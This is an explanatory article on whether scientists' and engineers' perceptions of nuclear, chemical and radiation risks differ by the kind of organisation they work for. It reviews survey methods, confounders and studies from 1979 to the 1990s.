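# Institutional affiliation and risk perception among scientists and engineers

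## What risk perception means and how it is measured

Risk perception is a person's own judgement of how dangerous something is. Psychologists began to measure it with rating scales in the 1970s, partly to understand why the public feared some technologies, especially nuclear power, so much more than engineers did. Researchers have done less work on whether disagreement about risk among scientists and engineers themselves depends on institutional affiliation, meaning the kind of organisation a person works for (a university, a company, a government body or a national laboratory). For example, a scientist at a company that builds a technology might estimate its risk differently from an equally trained scientist at a university.

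In *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* (1999), the psychologist Paul Slovic argued that risk assessment always mixes science with judgement, and that emotion, worldviews and values influence scientists as well as the public, particularly when scientists work at the limits of their expertise. If scientists' risk estimates don't come from training and evidence alone, employers could also influence them. Findings on whether employers do so depend a good deal on what researchers ask and whom they compare.

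### Risk, hazard and perceived risk

The Society for Risk Analysis (2018), a professional association of risk researchers, defines a hazard as a source of potential harm. A store of spent reactor fuel is a hazard, and so is a toxic chemical. Risk is harder to define, and the society's glossary accepts seven definitions, the simplest being the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence. Most ways of quantifying risk combine what could happen, how likely it is and how bad it would be. The fuel store is a hazard whether its building is sound or leaking, but the risk is greater if the building leaks.

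Combining likelihood and severity into one figure loses information. A certainty of 10 deaths and a 1% chance of 1,000 deaths have the same expected toll, 10 deaths, yet many people would call the second riskier. They haven't miscalculated, because they care about something the average leaves out.

Perceived risk is a person's judgement of a risk, usually given on a rating scale or as a probability. The term applies to a reactor physicist's judgement as much as to a shopkeeper's, and it does not imply error. Researchers can compare judgements about car accidents with death records. They have no such records for a waste repository that must hold for thousands of years, or for a catastrophe that has never happened, so a difference between two groups of scientists doesn't show which group is closer to the truth.

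### Three ways of asking

The most common measure is a rating scale. Hank Jenkins-Smith, a political scientist at the University of New Mexico, and his colleagues used a typical one in a 1990 survey of scientists and other groups in Colorado and New Mexico (*Perceptions of Risk in the Management of Nuclear Wastes*, 1991). Respondents rated four stages of the nuclear process, from energy production to permanent waste storage, on a scale from 1 (extreme risk) through 2 (a lot), 3 (some) and 4 (slight) to 5 (none), so a lower number means higher perceived risk. The scale is quick to use, but its labels have no fixed meaning, and two people who would predict the same number of accidents may choose different labels, such as "some" and "slight".

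A second way to measure risk perception is to ask how urgently government should act. Respondents to the same survey rated how critical it was for government to reduce the risk from each of seven hazards, including radioactive waste, nuclear energy, handguns and downhill skiing, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 10 (extremely). To correct for some people's tendency to rate everything as urgent, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues took each person's score for radioactive waste and subtracted their average score for the other six hazards.

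The two measures can give different results for the same people. The general public saw more risk in nuclear energy production than the scientists did, averaging 2.31 on the five-point scale against the scientists' 3.00. About 52% of the public saw extreme risk or a lot of risk, compared with 26% of the scientists. But their average ratings of the urgency of government action over nuclear energy were practically the same, at 7.10 for the public and 7.02 for the scientists. The public answered by telephone and the scientists by post, which may have affected the size of either gap but seems unlikely to have created one and erased the other. More likely, the urgency question also measures views about what government is for and how well it works. Someone who thinks reactors are fairly safe can still want strict regulation, perhaps because they believe regulation is what makes reactors safe.

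The third measure is a stated probability. The Society for Risk Analysis explains that a person who gives an event a subjective probability of 5% finds it as uncertain as drawing a red ball from an urn in which 5% of the balls are red. In debates about AI, "p(doom)" is the informal name for a person's probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. A probability is more exact than a rating if the question fixes the event and the date, but the answer can depend heavily on how the question is asked. A sample of 912 college graduates gave a median 5% chance of human extinction by 2100. In a follow-up that supplied examples of rare events and asked for odds, the median fell to about 1 in 15 million. Either the examples or the switch to odds could account for the drop, which is too large to reflect a real change in people's views.

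Answers on one measure of risk perception can't be converted into answers on another. A person who answers "slight risk" might mean a 1% chance of disaster or one in a million, and neither figure shows how urgently that person wants government to act. Two surveys with different results on whether risk perception varies by employer may have used different questions, so it helps to compare the questions first.

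### Dread, unfamiliarity and the views of experts

Much of the early research examined what people mean when they call something risky. In *Rating the Risks* (1979), Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein had groups of lay people and a group of experts judge the risk of 30 activities and technologies. Participants ranked the items, gave the least risky a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so 200 meant twenty times as risky. The experts' average scores followed estimated annual deaths closely, while the lay groups' scores did so only moderately.

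Part of the discrepancy came from how many deaths people expected in a disastrous year. Almost 40% of the lay respondents expected nuclear power to cause more than 10,000 deaths if the next year were disastrous, while an official reactor safety study had put the worst credible accident at 3,300 prompt deaths. The rest seemed to come from the qualities of the hazards themselves. Participants also rated each item on nine qualities, such as whether people face the risk voluntarily. Factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few dimensions behind many correlated ratings, reduced the nine to two. Slovic's later review, *Perception of risk* (1987), made these two dimensions well known. The first is dread, the sense that a hazard is uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal. The second is unfamiliarity, the sense that a hazard is new, poorly understood or slow to show its effects. Nuclear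 power scored at or near the extreme on all the undesirable qualities, but X-rays did not, although they also involve radiation.

Ratings of dread and lethality, together with people's own estimates of deaths, predicted the average lay score for each hazard almost perfectly. That result explains why people fear nuclear power more than X-rays, but it explains much less about why two people disagree over nuclear power, as scientists with different employers may disagree over one technology. Lennart Sjöberg's review of research on nuclear waste, *Risk Perception* (1998), concluded that most theories explained only a small or modest part of the level of perceived risk, and gave attitudes and moral values a crucial role.

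People also tend to see a technology as safer when they find it useful. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) describes this pattern as consistent across earlier work on several technologies, then applies the same rating method to AI. Scientists who build a technology presumably find it useful, so this pattern alone suggests they would rate its risks somewhat lower.

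Experts rate some risks lower than the public does and others higher, although this literature is usually summarized as showing that experts rate technological risks lower. In *Rating the Risks*, experts judged nuclear power much less risky than the lay groups did, but they judged surgery, X-rays and non-nuclear electric power *more* risky. Ann Bostrom gives another exception in *Risk Perceptions*. In 1987, experts at the US Environmental Protection Agency placed indoor radon and workers' exposure to chemicals at the top of a list of 31 environmental problems, while polls of the public put indoor air pollution much lower.

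Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Differences in Expert and Lay Judgments of Risk*, reviewed the nine empirical comparisons then available and found little evidence that experts judge risk differently from the public, or more accurately. The early studies had weak methods, and the later ones compared groups that also differed in social and demographic characteristics known to correlate with risk judgements. Only one earlier study had tested whether experts were more accurate about the size of risks, and Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2002), in *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgments*, pointed out that it relied on a mixed group of 15 experts. Studies have found a difference between experts and the public on nuclear risk often enough to take it seriously, but its cause is much less certain, and expertise is only one possible explanation. A study that recruits its nuclear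 experts from nuclear organisations cannot separate the effect of their knowledge from that of their workplace.

### Confounding and unrepresentative samples

Comparing scientists with other scientists removes the largest differences in education, but other differences remain. Any of these may be a confounder, a third factor related to both employer and perceived risk that can create a false link between them.

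The most obvious alternative explanation for a difference between employers is field of research. *Politics and scientific expertise* (Barke and Jenkins-Smith, 1993) analysed the answers of 1,011 scientists and engineers to a 1990 survey and found that life scientists perceived greater risks from nuclear energy and nuclear waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did. In a hypothetical case, engineers everywhere rate a hazard at 4 out of 10 and biologists everywhere rate it at 6. A company with 80 engineers and 20 biologists would then average 4.4, while a university department with 20 engineers and 80 biologists would average 5.6. The 1.2-point gap would look like an effect of employer, even though working at one place or the other had not changed anyone's rating.

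Sex and age can confound comparisons between employers in the same way. Women on average rate most technological hazards as riskier than men do, so an organisation that employs few women will tend to show a lower average. Politics is a less certain confounder, because a confounder must be linked to perceived risk as well as to employer. Political ideology often goes with views on technology, but when Jenkins-Smith and colleagues controlled for other influences, it was related to perceived nuclear waste risk only among state legislators, of the groups they studied.

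The usual remedy is to compare similar people, such as engineers with other engineers, or to use a statistical model to adjust for several factors at once. But if years in a company make people more conservative, holding politics constant hides part of the company's influence on how they perceive risk.

Adjustment cannot correct for a sample that excludes people the study needs to cover. Jenkins-Smith and colleagues drew their scientists from the American Association for the Advancement of Science, a general scientific society, and two-thirds of those they wrote to replied, a good rate for a postal survey. But a company engineer who had not joined the society could not have received the questionnaire. Willingness to answer may also vary with employer. If worried academics are more likely to reply than worried company employees, the survey will overstate the difference in perceived risk between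 the two groups.

A respondent's employer can be hard to classify. The 1990 questionnaire offered eight employer categories, including "federal agency", "private research" and "university", but none for a national laboratory. At the time, a private corporation ran Sandia National Laboratories, which paid for the survey, on behalf of the US Department of Energy, so a physicist there could reasonably have chosen any of several categories.

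### Reading an odds ratio

Studies that adjust for confounders often report the difference by employer as an odds ratio. Suppose 100 university scientists and 100 company scientists say whether a technology poses a high risk, and 40 of the first group and 25 of the second say yes. The odds of a yes are the number who say yes divided by the number who say no:

- university: 40 / 60 = 0.67
- company: 25 / 75 = 0.33

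The odds ratio for company against university scientists is 0.33 / 0.67, or 0.5. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference, and a ratio above 1 would mean that company scientists said yes more often. The ratio for university against company is 2. Company scientists have half the odds of saying yes, but they are a bit over six-tenths as likely to say it, because 25% of them said yes against 40% of university scientists. People often misread the ratio of 0.5 as meaning that company scientists are half as likely to say yes.

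To adjust for field, researchers usually fit a model of the form

log(odds of yes) = a + b × company + c × biologist

where "company" is 1 for company staff and 0 for everyone else, and "biologist" works the same way. The adjusted odds ratio for employer is then e^b, which compares company and university scientists within the same field.

A ratio estimated from a larger sample is more precise. In the invented example, the 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 0.27 to 0.91, so a true ratio of 1 is unlikely. With the same percentages but only 20 people in each group, the interval runs from 0.13 to 1.93, which is compatible with a large difference in either direction or no difference at all.

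### Four possible causes

Suppose a difference by employer survives all this. There are four main ways it could have come about.

Selection means that people with certain views choose, are hired by or stay in certain organisations. Better knowledge means that people who work with a technology know more about how it behaves and how its safeguards perform, and therefore judge its risk differently. Motivated reasoning means that people weigh evidence in favour of a conclusion they have an interest in reaching, such as that their own work is safe. Socialisation means that people take on the outlook of their colleagues and managers as they work in an organisation.

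The four can operate together, and some may raise perceived risk rather than lower it. An organisation may attract people who worry about a hazard, and insiders may know of faults that outsiders don't. But when company scientists do report lower risk, any of the four could produce the same odds ratio in a survey taken at a single date.

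## Surveys of scientists up to 1993

Most surveys of the early 1980s sorted people by role or profession, so they could not show whether scientists' views of risk varied with institutional affiliation. Two later studies compared scientists in different kinds of organisation, one on cancer-causing chemicals (published in 1986) and one on nuclear energy and nuclear waste (published in 1993). Both found differences by employer. Government scientists made the most cautious assumptions about chemicals, but scientists in federal organisations were among the less worried about nuclear risk.

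### Nuclear power and political ideology

After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania, American researchers mainly wanted to know why the public had turned against nuclear power when most technical people still supported it. Rothman and Lichter (1987), in *Elite Ideology and Risk Perception in Nuclear Energy Policy*, argued that growing concern about new technologies among certain elite groups was partly a surrogate for ideological criticism of American society. On this view, people who distrust big corporations will readily believe that their reactors are dangerous, and new safety data will do little to change their minds. Rothman and Lichter also argued that journalists' politics influenced coverage of nuclear energy, and that this coverage gave the public a false picture of what scientists thought.

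Their wider project included a survey of the people who made or influenced American nuclear policy. *Nuclear Power: The Decision Makers Speak* (Cohen and Lichter, 1983) reports on a questionnaire sent to 472 of them in October 1980, to which 58% replied. All 12 activists who replied judged the risks of nuclear power unacceptable, compared with 2% of the 127 people from the nuclear industry. The outside experts included scientists at national laboratories, consultants at nuclear service firms and social scientists who had directed energy projects, and about one in eight of them agreed with the activists. In a companion survey of energy scientists, about one in five did.

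These figures are poor evidence of a difference by employer, although the gap looks huge. Many of the respondents weren't scientists, and Cohen and Lichter chose them because they held influential posts. A utility president who thought the risks of nuclear power unacceptable would probably not have kept the job for long, and the director of an anti-nuclear group would have to oppose nuclear power.

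Comparing regulators is more useful. Almost nobody at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, found the risks unacceptable, compared with about three in eight at other agencies, mainly the Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency. Cohen and Lichter raised the possibility of regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to protect the industry it regulates, but noted that outside experts shared many of the commission's views. The commission may simply have employed more people with a background in nuclear engineering.

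The survey gives less support to the claim about ideology. Most of the activists rated 11 of 13 possible problems with nuclear power "very serious". Cohen and Lichter suggested that people who draw so few distinctions may have opposed nuclear power first and found the problems afterwards. By the same reasoning, industry executives may have supported nuclear power first and dismissed the problems afterwards, since only 1% of them called accidental releases of radioactivity very serious and only 3% said so of the plants' safety systems.

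Lichter and Rothman also polled 1,000 scientists and engineers picked at random from Who's Who listings. They described the results in *Whose 'expert' views on nuclear power?* (1986), which ran in The Christian Science Monitor shortly after the Chernobyl disaster. By about six to one, the respondents said American nuclear plants were safe, and two in three said they would live near a reactor. The scientists who opposed nuclear power wrote less for academic journals than the others did but much more for popular readers, so a newspaper reader would have overestimated how common their view was. The article did not break the answers down by employer.

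If politics influences how scientists perceive risk, their perceptions could differ by employer because conservative scientists might prefer company jobs and liberal scientists government jobs. To test this, a researcher needs to know each scientist's politics and employer.

### Engineers and people who live near hazards

Battelle, a research organisation that worked for the Department of Energy's Pacific Northwest Laboratory, surveyed six groups by post: nuclear engineers, chemical engineers, science writers, environmentalists, residents of six towns with a potentially hazardous industrial facility, and residents of six large cities. Earle (1981), in *Public Perceptions of Industrial Risks*, analysed the answers of 819 people. He asked them to describe in their own words what risks they associated with various facilities and who was in danger.

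The engineers mentioned harm to health less often than the science writers, environmentalists and city residents did. They more often named specific groups at risk, especially workers at the facility, while the other three groups tended to describe a danger to everyone, including future generations. This suggests that the engineers pictured a different kind of accident, in which the people nearest the equipment get hurt.

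The residents of the towns with hazardous facilities gave much the same answers as the engineers. Few of them can have had an engineer's training, so technical knowledge alone is unlikely to explain the pattern. People who live beside a power station may get used to it or depend on its wages and taxes, and those who fear it most may move away. The same influences could affect engineers at a nuclear company.

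Earle sampled the engineers through national professional organisations and did not separate them by employer, so a professor of nuclear engineering and a reactor designer would have been in the same group. He chose the groups for contrast and did not claim they represented any wider population.

The survey shows how much the form of a question can affect the answers. In a companion study that used fixed rating scales, respondents did not distinguish a nuclear waste site from a toxic chemical site. When respondents answered in their own words, they associated the chemical site mainly with pollution and the nuclear site mainly with leaks that could affect everyone, including future generations.

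### Occupational health scientists and cancer

In 1978 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration held two months of hearings on a proposal for identifying and regulating carcinogens. Frances Lynn, an environmental researcher at the University of North Carolina, analysed the responses and suspected that people's scientific assumptions depended partly on where they worked. Lynn (1986) tested this idea in *The Interplay of Science and Values in Assessing and Regulating Environmental Risks* by interviewing 136 occupational physicians and industrial hygienists (specialists who measure and control workplace hazards) who worked in industry, government or universities.

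One of her questions was about the dose-response model, the assumed relation between the size of an exposure and the harm it causes. Regulators need such a model because much of the evidence comes from high doses, while most workers receive low ones. Suppose a high dose of a chemical gives cancer to 100 of every 10,000 workers. Under a linear model, a hundredth of that dose would give cancer to one worker in 10,000. Under a threshold model, the body can withstand damage below a certain dose, so the smaller exposure might cause no cancer. A regulator who accepts the threshold model can therefore allow higher exposures.

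A committee of the National Academy of Sciences had found no conclusive biological evidence for either model. A competent scientist could defend either one, so studying which one scientists chose was a good way to look for influences other than evidence.

Lynn found that 80% of the industry scientists believed that carcinogens have thresholds, compared with 61% of the university scientists and 37% of the government scientists. She also asked whether a substance that has been conclusively shown to cause tumours in laboratory animals should count as a carcinogen that poses a risk to people. Of the industry scientists, 27% agreed, compared with 52% of the university scientists and 69% of the government scientists. On both questions, the industry scientists favoured the assumption that makes a chemical look safer, the government scientists favoured the more cautious one, and the university scientists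 came in between.

These differences are large. The odds of believing in a threshold were 80/20, or 4, in industry and 37/63, or 0.59, in government, which gives an odds ratio of 6.8. With about 45 people in each group, chance would very rarely produce a gap that large. Lynn reported that the differences remained after she controlled for age, sex, region, religion and family background.

That list did not include politics, which was related to both employer and scientific belief. About 74% of the industry scientists had voted for Ronald Reagan in the 1980 presidential election. In Lynn's table of votes, 31 of the 39 Reagan voters (79%) believed in thresholds, compared with 18 of the 36 who had voted for Jimmy Carter (50%).

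These numbers can be used to estimate roughly how much of the difference between industry and government scientists could be due to politics. If belief in thresholds depended only on a person's vote, about 72% of the industry scientists would believe in them, since 74% voted for Reagan. Even if every government scientist had voted for Carter, 50% of them would believe in thresholds. Voting could then account for a gap of at most 22 percentage points, about half of the 43 points that Lynn found. A vote is a crude measure of someone's politics, and 75 people is a small sample, but politics seems unlikely to be the whole explanation.

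Two-thirds of the industry scientists wanted no change to the rules that protect employees from risks such as cancer, and very few favoured weaker environmental regulation. About 89% supported reducing cancer risks even if the average price of goods rose. But 82% of the industry scientists thought that events such as Three Mile Island had led people to exaggerate the risks of advanced technology. The other two groups were more evenly divided on this question.

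Lynn took the names of industry physicians from a professional association's membership list, but got the names of the other physicians from heads of university departments and government agencies. Department heads may have suggested colleagues who thought as they did. Lynn conducted the interviews herself, in three regions of the eastern half of the country. Each group was so small that she had little statistical power to separate the effect of employer from the effects of other characteristics. Her study is good evidence that these groups differed, but weaker evidence of why they did.

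### The 1990 survey of Colorado and New Mexico

The 1990 survey that Jenkins-Smith and his colleagues ran from the University of New Mexico covered far more scientists, in Colorado and New Mexico. Both states had large federal nuclear facilities and long-running disputes about them. Colorado had the Rocky Flats weapons plant, and New Mexico had two national laboratories and the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, an underground site for radioactive waste. The researchers developed the questions after holding discussion groups with environmentalists and people from business and industry. In July they mailed the questionnaire to random samples of American Association for the Advancement of Science members in physics, biology, geology, chemistry, medicine and engineering.

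In Colorado, 570 of the 923 scientists surveyed replied, as did 441 of 590 in New Mexico. The paper's table gives the response rates as 67% and 75%. The New Mexico figure is right, but 570 out of 923 is 62%. The 67% may be a mistake, since it matches the rate for both states combined, or the researchers may have left out people whom the letters never reached.

The team also surveyed business association members, members of the Sierra Club (an environmental organisation), state legislators and the general public. All five groups rated the risk of four stages of the nuclear process: energy production, temporary on-site storage of waste, transport, and permanent storage. The table gives each group's average on the five-point scale, from 1 (extreme risk) to 5 (no risk). The last two columns show how urgent each group considered government action on radioactive waste. The raw score runs from 1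 to 10, and the standardised score is the raw score minus the person's average for six other hazards.

| Group | Replies | Production | Temporary storage | Transport | Permanent storage | Raw urgency | Standardised urgency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists | 1,011 | 3.00 | 2.91 | 3.00 | 3.16 | 7.66 | 2.55 |
| State legislators | 98 | 2.92 | 2.70 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 7.30 | 2.73 |
| Business members | 821 | 2.85 | 2.73 | 2.73 | 2.87 | 7.73 | 3.11 |
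| General public | 1,098 | 2.31 | 2.18 | 2.06 | 2.26 | 8.45 | 3.25 |
| Sierra Club members | 947 | 2.05 | 2.06 | 2.00 | 2.02 | 9.23 | 3.28 |

Scientists considered permanent storage the safest stage and temporary storage the riskiest, roughly as someone who favoured moving the waste to a permanent site would. Sierra Club members rated all four stages almost the same. In *Modeling the Effects of Uncertainty on Fear of Nuclear Waste*, Bassett and Jenkins-Smith (1992) averaged the four ratings for three of the groups. The averages were 3.01 for the scientists, 2.78 for the business members and 2.01 for the Sierra Club members. Both gaps were far too large to be due to chance.

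The business members therefore saw slightly more risk than the scientists did, which suggests that working in business is not enough to make people play down technological risk. But these members belonged to general business associations, and few of them can have had a financial interest in nuclear power.

The urgency scores show how much of a group's concern is specific to nuclear waste. Sierra Club members scored 1.57 points higher than scientists on the raw measure but only 0.73 points higher on the standardised one. More than half of the difference came from their greater concern about hazards in general. Business members and scientists had nearly the same raw score, but business members wanted less government action on the other hazards, so their concern about radioactive waste was higher relative to those hazards.

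The standardised score has a flaw, because nuclear energy is one of the six hazards in the average. Suppose two people both give radioactive waste a 10 and agree about the other five hazards, but the first gives nuclear energy a 4 and the second gives it a 10. The second person's standardised score is one point lower, even though they are more worried about nuclear energy. The score therefore understates the concern of people who worry about everything nuclear.

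Respondents also stated how certain they were of their beliefs about the risks. Sierra Club members who were more certain saw much more risk. Among scientists, Bassett and Jenkins-Smith found no relation between certainty and perceived risk. Scientists were generally the most likely of the three groups to say they would change their beliefs if a neutral source gave them new information. All three groups said they would more readily raise their estimate of the risk than lower it.

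The scientists complained about the questionnaire more than any other group. Jenkins-Smith and colleagues expected this, because they had written the questions for people with an average education, and a choice among five labels can frustrate a specialist. A physicist who thinks one type of container is safe and another is not has no good way to express that on the scale.

### The difference by employer

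Richard Barke, a political scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and Jenkins-Smith then compared the 1,011 scientists with one another in *Politics and scientific expertise*. Scientists in universities and in state or local governments tended to see greater risks in nuclear energy and nuclear waste than business consultants and scientists in federal organisations or private research laboratories did. The association between type of employer and perceived risk was statistically significant and independent of field of research.

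The paper's abstract does not give the size of the difference by employer, which could have been anywhere from slight to considerable. In a sample this large, even a small difference can be statistically significant. The scientists' ratings of nuclear energy production had a standard deviation of about 0.9, going by the published percentages. If the sample had split evenly into two groups of about 500, a difference of 0.11 points on the five-point scale would have been statistically significant. With two groups of 200, the minimum would have been about 0.18 points. Scientists and the general public differed by 0.69 points on the same question.

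State and local government scientists, like academics, were among the more worried groups, so summaries that contrast "industry and weapons laboratories" with "academics" simplify the result. The abstract does not list companies that build or run reactors among the less worried groups, and the business consultants may have advised firms of any kind. The abstract does not mention weapons laboratories at all, and their staff may have fallen into more than one group. For example, the University of California ran Los Alamos, one of New Mexico's two national laboratories, so some scientists there may have counted as university employees. If they saw less risk than other university scientists, including them would have made the measured difference smaller than the real one.

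Barke and Jenkins-Smith's result seems to conflict with Lynn's if all government employers are treated alike. Lynn's government scientists, who specialised in workers' health, made more cautious assumptions than anyone else surveyed. Many federal scientists in Colorado and New Mexico probably worked for organisations that made or used nuclear materials, while state and local governments had to deal with residents who worried about nearby federal sites. Cohen and Lichter had found a similar split between the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and other federal agencies. The three surveys suggest that an organisation's relationship to the hazard matters more in shaping scientists' views of risk than whether it is public or private. None of them tested this directly, but it fits their results better than a simple contrast between industry and everyone else.

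*Politics and scientific expertise* also reported significant differences by employer on questions beyond nuclear risk: how much priority scientists gave to environmental risks, how close they thought environmental disaster was, and whether they would impose risks on people who had not consented. These results make better knowledge a less convincing explanation for the differences between employers. A physicist at a federal laboratory may rate nuclear waste as less risky because he or she knows how the containers perform, but can't determine from that whether it is acceptable to impose a risk on people without their consent. Differences on that question are more likely to come from selection, or from a general outlook that people acquire at work.

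The results also bear on Rothman and Lichter's argument. Political ideology was not an important predictor of perceived nuclear risk among the scientists in the 1990 survey. Yet Barke, Silva and Jenkins-Smith (2006), in *From Experts' Beliefs to Safety Standards*, cited the 1993 paper as evidence that scientists associate technological risks with political and social values. These statements can both be true if a specific belief, for example about consent to risk, predicts a scientist's view of nuclear waste much better than his or her place on a scale from liberal to conservative.

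### Differences by field and sex

The life scientists in the 1990 sample, who perceived the greatest nuclear risks, also perceived more environmental risk overall than physicists, chemists and engineers did. They strongly opposed imposing risks on people without their consent and preferred stricter environmental management. *Politics and scientific expertise* also reported some variation within the life sciences and within the physical sciences, mostly over which public problems deserved priority. Biologists study what radiation does to living things and engineers study how to contain it, so their training could draw their attention to different parts of the problem. But students who care about the environment may also be more likely to choose biology.

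Barke, Jenkins-Smith and Slovic (1997), in *Risk Perceptions of Men and Women Scientists*, used the same survey to compare men and women. Men saw substantially less risk in nuclear technologies than women did. Differences in level of scientific training and in attitudes to nature or technology did not explain this. The effects of sex and field were additive. As a hypothetical example, if women rated a risk 0.3 points riskier than men did, and life scientists rated it 0.4 points riskier than physicists did, a female life scientist would on average rate it 0.7 points riskier than a male physicist would.

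If men and women who are trained scientists also differ in how they perceive risk, the difference in the general public can't be explained by women knowing less about the technology, as it often is. Flynn, Slovic and Mertz (1994), in *Gender, Race, and Perception of Environmental Health Risks*, found another reason to doubt that explanation in a national survey of 1,275 white and 214 nonwhite Americans. White women saw much higher risks than white men, but nonwhite women and men gave quite similar answers. White men gave lower ratings than everyone else. A difference between men and women that appears in one racial group and not in another probably has more to do with people's position in society than with sex itself.

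Sex would have to be a strong confounder to matter much in the comparison of employers. Suppose women rated nuclear risk 0.4 points worse than men and made up 20% of university scientists but only 10% of federal ones. Sex would then create a gap of 0.04 points between the two groups, below the 0.11 needed for significance in an evenly divided sample.

Non-response bias is harder to rule out. Jenkins-Smith and colleagues checked whether people who replied late, who might resemble those who never replied, saw more or less risk than people who replied early. They found no difference, but they tested only groups with response rates below 60%, and the scientists' rate was higher. Finding no difference among the scientists would still not have ruled out a bias that varied with employer.

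The choice of states could have affected the result in either direction. Years of argument over Rocky Flats and the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant may have made federal scientists and their local critics disagree more than they would have in a state without nuclear sites. But the national laboratories also hired many of the local physicists and engineers, and friendships and joint projects between laboratory and university scientists could have brought their views closer together. The sample came from a single general scientific society, whose members may take more interest in public questions than scientists who belong only to specialist societies.

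The survey took place four years after Chernobyl and classified people by where they worked in the summer of 1990. A physicist who had left Los Alamos for a university the year before would have counted as a university scientist, even though most of their experience with nuclear materials came from Los Alamos.

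## National laboratory staff and the Union of Concerned Scientists

The 1990 survey found a difference by employer, but its categories did not distinguish people who worked at nuclear weapons laboratories. Three years later, much the same team sent the same questionnaire to technical staff at four US Department of Energy laboratories and to members of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an organisation founded in 1969 that often criticises nuclear programmes. The laboratory staff saw about half as much risk in handling nuclear weapons as the Union members did, and more of them believed that small doses of radiation do little or no harm. The two groups were more alike on safety standards, where about half of each recommended a more cautious assumption than the one they thought was correct.

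### The survey of 1993 and 1994

The survey is more than a decade older than the main analysis of its radiation answers, which dates from 2006. The same counts of replies appear in *Public Perspectives of Nuclear Weapons in the Post-Cold War Environment* (Jenkins-Smith, Herron and Barke, 1994), a report for Sandia National Laboratories, which paid for the work. Union members answered between August and December 1993, and laboratory staff between October 1993 and March 1994. The team also telephoned 1,301 members of the public in the summer of 1993 but did not ask them the technical questions.

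Of those invited, 55% of the Union members (1,155 people) and 53% of the laboratory staff (1,226) replied. Two of the four laboratories, Sandia and Los Alamos, did weapons research, while Lawrence Berkeley and Pacific Northwest normally did not. The response rate was 30% at Los Alamos, 70% at Sandia and 83% at Lawrence Berkeley, and about half of all the laboratory replies came from Sandia. Five more laboratories declined to take part, including Lawrence Livermore, the country's third weapons laboratory. The laboratory results are therefore a poor guide to laboratory scientists in general.

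This questionnaire did include an employer category that fitted the laboratories, "federally funded research and development center", but only 85% of the laboratory staff chose it. The rest chose "federal agency", "university" or something else, so laboratory scientists probably spread more widely across the employer categories in the 1990 survey.

For the radiation questions, Barke and colleagues kept only people with a master's degree or a doctorate, which left 872 laboratory staff and 865 Union members. Physical scientists made up 39% of each group, but engineers made up 47% of the laboratory group and 11% of the Union group, while life scientists made up 4% and 29%. The Union members were nearly ten years older on average (54 against 44), and more of them had doctorates.

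### Nuclear weapons

Jenkins-Smith and colleagues averaged eight answers into an index of the risk of managing American nuclear weapons. Six covered making, testing, moving, storing and dismantling the weapons, and storing the leftover radioactive material. The other two covered unauthorised use and accidental explosion. The researchers built similar indices for external threats (nuclear war, the spread of nuclear weapons and nuclear terrorism), the usefulness of the weapons to national security, and the economic benefits of defence work. All the indices run from 0 to 10.

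| Group | Risk of managing US weapons | External nuclear threats | Usefulness for security | Economic benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory staff | 3.0 | 6.9 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Union members | 5.9 | 6.2 | 4.6 | 3.4 |
| General public | 6.2 | 6.2 | 6.5 | 5.0 |

The laboratory staff rated external threats higher than either of the other groups did, and 90% of them thought the breakup of the Soviet Union had made the spread of nuclear weapons more likely, against 76% of Union members. In contrast, they gave low ratings to the risks that American nuclear institutions manage. Motivated reasoning could explain this combination, which makes the laboratories' work look both safe and necessary. Selection could also explain it, because someone who thinks foreign weapons are a grave threat has a good reason to join a weapons laboratory.

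The laboratory staff's answers on spending are harder to explain by self-interest. About two-thirds wanted to spend less on developing and testing new nuclear weapons, and nearly half opposed research that might lead to new types. But most wanted to maintain or increase spending on the ability to develop weapons in the future, which would have kept many of them employed.

Jenkins-Smith and colleagues thought the laboratory staff might rate accidents as less likely because they knew more about how the weapons and their safeguards work. Differences in ideology or culture were another possible explanation. The survey allows a rough test of the first idea, because respondents rated their own scientific knowledge of nuclear technology from 1 to 7. Each extra point of self-rated knowledge was associated with 0.4 points less perceived risk among laboratory staff and 0.16 points less among Union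 members.

Laboratory staff and Union members who rated their knowledge equally still disagreed, and the gap was wider among those who considered themselves well informed. The report's regression lines imply a gap of about 1.8 points at a self-rating of 1 and about 3.3 points at a self-rating of 7. Better-informed laboratory staff also found nuclear weapons more useful, while better-informed Union members found them less useful. Because people rated their own knowledge, a weapons engineer's 7 may reflect much more knowledge of safeguards than a university physicist's 7, but it would still be hard to explain the results by knowledge alone.

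Among laboratory staff, 71% agreed that the rarity of serious accidents in American nuclear energy was a strong argument that the technology is safe, compared with 24% of Union members. In both groups, people who had more trust in the Departments of Defense and Energy and in national laboratory scientists saw less risk than those who trusted them less.

### Three models of low-level radiation

Like the chemical carcinogens Lynn asked about, radiation clearly causes cancer at high doses, and the dispute is about its effects at low doses. The survey offered the linear and threshold models, as in the debate over chemicals, and a third, supralinear model, in which a tenth of the dose carries more than a tenth of the risk. For radiation, the linear model is usually called "linear no-threshold", because it assumes some extra risk at any dose above zero.

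According to the National Academies' *Scientific Basis for Radiation Protection* (2022), if 100 people each receive 100 millisieverts (a unit of radiation dose) over their lives, the linear model predicts that about one of them will develop cancer from the radiation, while about 42 will develop cancer from other causes. American rules allow a nuclear plant worker up to 50 millisieverts a year.

Suppose 1,000 people receive 10 millisieverts each, and all three models give the same risk at 100 millisieverts. The linear model predicts one extra cancer. A model with a threshold above 10 millisieverts predicts none. A supralinear model predicts more than one, or about three if risk grows with the square root of dose. Studies of exposed people have not shown which model is correct because one extra cancer among about 420 others is extremely hard to detect.

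Laboratory biology hasn't settled whether the linear model is accurate, either. *The scientific nature of the linear no-threshold (LNT) model* describes some critics who argue that the model underestimates the risk because irradiated cells can affect their neighbours, and others who argue that it overestimates the risk because cells adapt to low doses.

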